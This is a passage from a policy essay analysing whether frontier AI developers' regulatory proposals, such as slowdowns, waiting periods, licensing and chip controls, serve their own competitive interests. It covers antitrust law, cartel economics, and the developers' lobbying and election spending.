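| July letter | Not specified, though the signatories wrote of "frontier-wide progress" | Everyone near the frontier; leader only in Anthropic's preferred version |
| September essay | All frontier developers in democracies | Everyone near the frontier |
| November waiting period | Developers of models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Unclear |
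| November capability thresholds | Any frontier developer whose safeguards fall short | Everyone near the frontier, until they improve their safeguards |
| Anthropic's own delays | Anthropic | Leader only, when Anthropic leads |

In his August reply to Baker, Amodei said Anthropic preferred a version of the July letter that would slow "the very best models" without constraining developers that are catching up. That design supports his claim that the proposal would help challengers.

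In September, however, he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That fits a limit on all the leading developers, which would keep the leader in front, but not a limit on the leader alone, which would reduce its advantage. Whether the rule would hurt or protect Anthropic therefore depends on whether a law limited only the leader or all the leading developers.

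The waiting period could slow only the leader or slow its followers too, because Amodei's wording doesn't specify what a model's capabilities must be "greater" than. Suppose the leader finishes a model on January 1, 2027, and a follower finishes an equally capable one on March 1. If the 60-day wait applies only to models better than any that already exist, the leader can start using its model for research on March 2 and the follower can start on March 1, so the leader loses its two-month advantage in research. If the wait applies to any model better than its developer's previous one, the follower has to wait until April 30 and the leader keeps its advantage.

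The capability thresholds fall in between. The leader would reach each threshold first and would have to do the safety work while others caught up. Later developers could meet the requirement with less work if the leader published its methods. Otherwise, each would have to repeat the work, making the threshold more of a barrier.

Chinese developers are like the fourth firm in the quota example, because an American law would not slow their research. Parekh cites an estimate from Amodei that they were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Amodei would keep the export controls on chips in place while American developers slowed down. If similar controls held the fourth firm to 5 units, the price would be 35 and each quota-holder would earn 700, which is more than the 625 each earned before there was a quota or a fourth firm. A slowdown that would cost American developers money by itself could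 therefore be profitable when combined with controls on their Chinese rivals.

### Why not just slow down?

In reply to the September essay, David Sacks said that developers could slow down if they wished. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) presented this reply as exposing the companies. Sacks's challenge is fair, because no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to train models as fast as they can.

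The developers cite competition, writing in the July letter that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The quota example illustrates this pressure. If one firm voluntarily cuts its sales to 20 while the other two stay at 25, the price rises to 30. The volunteer earns 600, less than before, and each rival earns 750. If all three then agree to sell 20, each earns 800, but a firm that breaks the agreement and sells 30 earns 900. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. All the firms do better if they all hold back, but each gains by selling more while the others hold back.

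A slowdown by a single developer might also do little for safety, as Anthropic argued in February when it dropped its promise to pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Anthropic added that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This is in tension with Amodei's claim that pacing would help challengers. Helping challengers is good for competition, but by Anthropic's own reasoning it is good for safety only if they are careful.

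OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported, and Anthropic has now delayed a model by at least six weeks. Competition did not prevent either step. Sacks is still partly right, because competition helps explain why no developer has volunteered for a year-long delay.

The developers' answer also does not settle whether their motives are good, because members of a cartel face the same problem. They would earn more if everyone held back, but they need someone to punish cheats. A government that enforced a slowdown would solve that problem for the developers, whether they wanted the slowdown for safety or for profit.

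### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. An agreement to limit output is the classic example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a court could treat an agreed pause as illegal per se.

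Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry. But a company that relied on such leniency could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

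The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that it needs to be effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

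The first lawsuit came within ten days of the September essay. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that the four companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Executives who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But the theory of harm is sound, because subscribers who pay the same price for slower improvement are worse off.

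AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both an exemption and more safety regulation (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

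Companies that expect Congress to act slowly might sincerely want both a law and an antitrust exemption. But a good enough law would make the exemption largely unnecessary. Felstead points out that developers required by statute to stop at certain capability thresholds would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Amodei's November outline is closer to such a statute than the agreement among companies that he suggested in September.

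An exemption would also let the firms set the limit themselves, whereas a law would leave that to a regulator. If the three firms in the quota example set their own quota, they would choose about 16.7 units each, because this gives them the highest possible profit, 833. A regulator concerned with safety would have no reason to choose that figure and might set a higher or lower one. An exemption is therefore the version of the slowdown most likely to become the cartel that Sacks warned about.

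Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test results or security methods does not limit anyone's output, so the companies could start there while they wait for Congress.

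### Too convenient, or too small

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

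The point about winning is strong if the limit applies to everyone near the frontier, since that would preserve Anthropic's lead. It is weaker if the limit applies only to the leader, and it does not explain why Anthropic delayed its own model when no competitor had promised to follow. Karpf's prediction that Anthropic will revise its plans has some support, since the company had already dropped its promise to pause and its new measures are only experiments. The share sale went ahead in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay, and public shareholders may object if a longer delay costs them money.

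Critics had raised similar doubts in June, when Anthropic first said it might pause if others did. Scientific American noted that the statement came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Mark Riedl, who had also criticised OpenAI's licensing proposal, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. A warning that a product may soon be able to improve itself can also attract investors.

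Karpf's larger objection is that companies should not design their own oversight. He would prefer more aggressive enforcement by agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Fines and lawsuits would fall on the developers that cause harm, whether or not they lead the field, so enforcement would be less likely to preserve the developers' current ranking. But penalties usually come after the harm, which would be too late to prevent the catastrophes that Amodei fears.

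Other critics think the proposals ask far too little of Anthropic. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

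If these critics are right that the 14-day wait does little, it can't burden or protect Anthropic much. A slowdown of several years would burden and protect it far more. It would also have to include Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake the companies that had stopped. But a quota enriches the firms under it unless a competitor is exempt. The slowdown that these critics consider safe would exempt no competitor, so it would give the leading companies their best chance of staying ahead.

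## What the cases share, and where the test gives wrong answers

A long slowdown could cost Anthropic more than any other rule it has backed and still keep it ahead of its rivals. The table therefore separates each rule's cost from its effect on competition. "Proposer" means the developers that asked for, backed or helped shape the rule.

| Case | Does it cover the proposer? | New work for the proposer? | Cost relative to revenue | Effect on entry, prices or the lead | Does the burden follow the risk? |
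|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 licence | Yes, for future models | Some; it already tested, but would have needed approval | Worst for a challenger with one model | Could have kept challengers out | Partly; few reliable tests existed |
| SB 1047, which Anthropic helped amend | Yes, once its models grew | Yes, including audits | Worst for a new frontier lab; no direct cost for most startups | Small, unless Meta stopped publishing weights | Partly; small dangerous models escaped |
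| State transparency laws | Yes | Little, except for Illinois's audits | Low for every large developer | Very small | Partly; laggards pay more, but capable firms with low revenue pay little |
| Limits on Chinese firms | No | No | None for Anthropic or OpenAI; heavy for Chinese labs | Lengthens the American lead | Disputed |
| Tests and limits for open-weight models | Yes, if closed models must pass too | Little | Low for closed developers; could rule out open release | Could remove free competitors | Yes, as far as closed models' safeguards work |
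| Mandatory testing, 2026 | Yes | Anthropic's plan: yes. OpenAI's: little | Low for the leaders; none for small startups under Anthropic's plan | Small, unless the government blocks a new lab's only model | Yes at first; less as training gets cheaper |
| Standards bodies and testing institutes | Yes | Little | Higher for newcomers | May delay newcomers | Unknown |
| Slowdown | Yes | Yes | High for the leaders; none for startups | Could preserve the lead or raise prices | Yes, if the most capable models are the most dangerous |

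### Who escapes the cost

Seven of the eight proposals in the table cover the proposer, so a developer can nearly always say that a rule it proposes applies to it too. Far fewer would make the developer do much that it was not already doing. The clearest examples of those that would are SB 1047, Anthropic's testing plan, the slowdown and the Illinois audits.

Rules for American developers mostly exempt small firms, as Anthropic's testing framework does. Rules aimed at Chinese firms, such as the chip controls, exempt the developers that asked for them, including Anthropic. Limits on open weights can formally apply to every developer but mainly restrict those that release open weights. The charge that developers burden their rivals is therefore weakest for startups, the group that Sacks usually mentions, and stronger for Chinese and open-weight competitors.

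The American firm most at risk from these rules is a new lab that has raised enough money to reach the frontier but has little to sell. It could have lost months waiting for a licence, SB 1047 could have required it to get an audit before its first sale, and Anthropic's plan could have blocked its only model.

The same developer can also score differently from one case to the next, so its record on one rule is a poor guide to who would bear the cost of the next. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2026 backed both an Illinois audit requirement and an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from lawsuits. Anthropic campaigns for chip controls that cost it almost nothing directly and for a waiting period that could cost it a great deal.

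The rules that governments have adopted also tend to burden their backers the least. Governments have adopted California's and New York's transparency laws and the chip controls, but not the licence, SB 1047, the power to block releases or the compulsory wait. Illinois's audits are the main exception. The pattern may arise because lawmakers drop whatever companies resist, or because companies feel free to support burdensome rules that have little chance of passing.

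### Six errors

The five questions can lead to a wrong verdict in six ways if a proposer is judged self-serving when its proposal burdens rivals more than itself, and cleared when the reverse is true.

The test makes a fair proposal look self-serving when the rule burdens rivals more because their products are more dangerous. The matched comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 is an example, because a fair rule could be stricter with GLM-5.2, which its developer can't withdraw.

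The test also wrongly makes a proposal look self-serving when rivals have neglected a practice worth requiring. SB 53 made more work for developers that had published their risk assessments late or in little detail, as a reporting law is meant to. The test doesn't show whether a practice is worth requiring, and the developer that invented it is not the best judge of that.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a rule doesn't serve its proposer's interests because it binds the proposer. The quota example shows how such a rule can raise the proposer's profits, and a slowdown that covered every developer near the frontier could do the same. Detecting this requires comparing the proposer's profits with and without the rule, rather than looking only at compliance costs.

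Thresholds become outdated, so an answer that is right today may be wrong in two years. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was a strong model that fell well below Anthropic's compute threshold. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would shift some of the burden to challengers.

Proposals also change before they become law. Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its June framework, so anyone who scored only the framework would have overestimated how strictly the company was asking Congress to regulate it.

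A company can also ask for a strict rule because it expects never to have to obey it. Such a request carries little risk, even if the rule would bind the company as well as its rivals. OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal, which was not part of any bill, may be an example, though nobody outside the company knows what OpenAI expected. A company's private statements and spending can help show whether it really wants the rule.

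### What researchers have found about companies' aims

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts held in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers from the United States, Britain and the EU, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

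Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that capture might lead to weak rules or none at all.

Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of them the expert doubted that it was happening. One said that developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is much weaker now, given how much Anthropic earns. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable point about frontier models.

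A former congressional staffer said large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid spending more on compliance themselves while forcing competitors up to the same level. SB 53 did something close to this a year and a half later. Interviewees also described a challenger lobbying in its own interest. Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

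Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private. They cite press reports for this, including Perrigo's on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so their claim doesn't independently confirm that story. The study collects informed opinion from a small group, some of whom the researchers found through referrals, and it can't show how often companies succeed.

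It does point to a weakness in the test. A rule too weak to bind anyone puts no burden on rivals either, so it passes all five questions. The experts worried mostly about an outcome that a search for burdens on rivals would miss.

A newer study by Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles about AI policy. The team had collected 25 of these, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article and marked which of 27 "capture mechanisms" it described, from lobbying to hyping a technology. They found 249 instances, and the most common argument companies or officials used to justify them was that regulation stifles innovation.

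The 249 instances are not a count of captured rules, because the list of mechanisms includes breaking existing law, such as copyright law, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not test whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Labeling the articles also required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their answers, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. No item on the list describes a company seeking stricter rules to burden its competitors, although "lobbying" could include this.

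Neither study gives much support to the idea that developers routinely ask for strict rules as a barrier to rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Accusing a company of doing so can itself be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, uses its title as the term for companies complaining of capture in order to defeat a regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such complaints when they suit the company making them, and include Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

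### What companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spends the most among the developers. It spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, compared with $4.4 million for Amazon and $3.6 million for Google (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million in the third (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

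Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog POGO, found that the two companies and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

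These totals can't be divided into money for regulation and money against it. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)), and rules on these would burden the company very differently. Meta also lobbies on issues such as privacy and digital taxes.

### Campaign money for and against AI rules

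Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups support or oppose particular candidates. Most of the money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while its rival, Public First, advocates stronger safeguards.

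*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. OpenAI itself says it is staying out of the midterm elections (Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*).

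Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, on condition that none of it is used to influence elections. Its announcement of the first donation was vague about this condition, and the confusion probably helped Public First look like a match for Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Anthropic's employees have personally given another $5.29 million to candidates and political groups, including $1 million from Amodei to Public First, according to Transformer's election tracker.

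Leading the Future and Public First disagree less than their rivalry suggests. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, both networks support some guardrails and differ most over federal preemption. Their spending was also closer than critics of the industry sometimes claim. By July 2026 Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million on the elections and Public First $20.8 million, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks the technology industry's political spending, though Leading the Future still had $51.2 million left.

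Much of this was spent on one Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

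AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to Stan. Meta has set aside $65 million to help elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It also shares a super PAC with Google for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. It lists Anthropic among the donors, so the total may include money that can't go to campaigns.

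### What spending against a rule reveals

The amount a donor spends against a rule gives a rough minimum for what the donor expects the rule to cost. For a donor who cares only about profit, spending S dollars to lower the chance of a rule by p is worthwhile only if the rule would cost the donor more than S/p. If Leading the Future's donors thought that spending $8.1 million against Bores would make a strict federal law one percentage point less likely, they must have expected that law to cost them more than $810 million. If they expected a drop of ten points, the minimum would be $81 million.

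Even $81 million would cover about 15 years of the $5.3 million a year that a law like SB 53 cost the laggard in the earlier example. The donors therefore probably feared something more burdensome than transparency reports, such as blocked releases, or wanted to influence more than one vote. Sledge says the model for these groups is to build a huge fund and use it to punish candidates who favour regulation the donors dislike. A defeat for Bores could have warned other politicians, even though the RAISE Act was already law.

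The calculation is limited because donors who think regulation is wrong in principle may spend more than a rule would cost them. It also doesn't measure rivals' costs, and a company may fight a rule that would hurt its competitors even more. Spending can also fall without donors becoming less afraid of regulation. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that public hostility to AI was why only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of what the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

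Money spent in favour of a rule is harder to interpret. Anthropic's $40 million is some evidence that it wants its proposals to pass, because a company that expected them to fail would have less reason to pay to promote them. But the sum is only about 0.06% of a year's revenue at the August 2026 rate, and it may also buy a reputation for caution. When Anthropic announced the second half of the gift, it called for giving the government power to block dangerous models, which would bind Anthropic, and for tighter controls on chips, which would bind its Chinese rivals.
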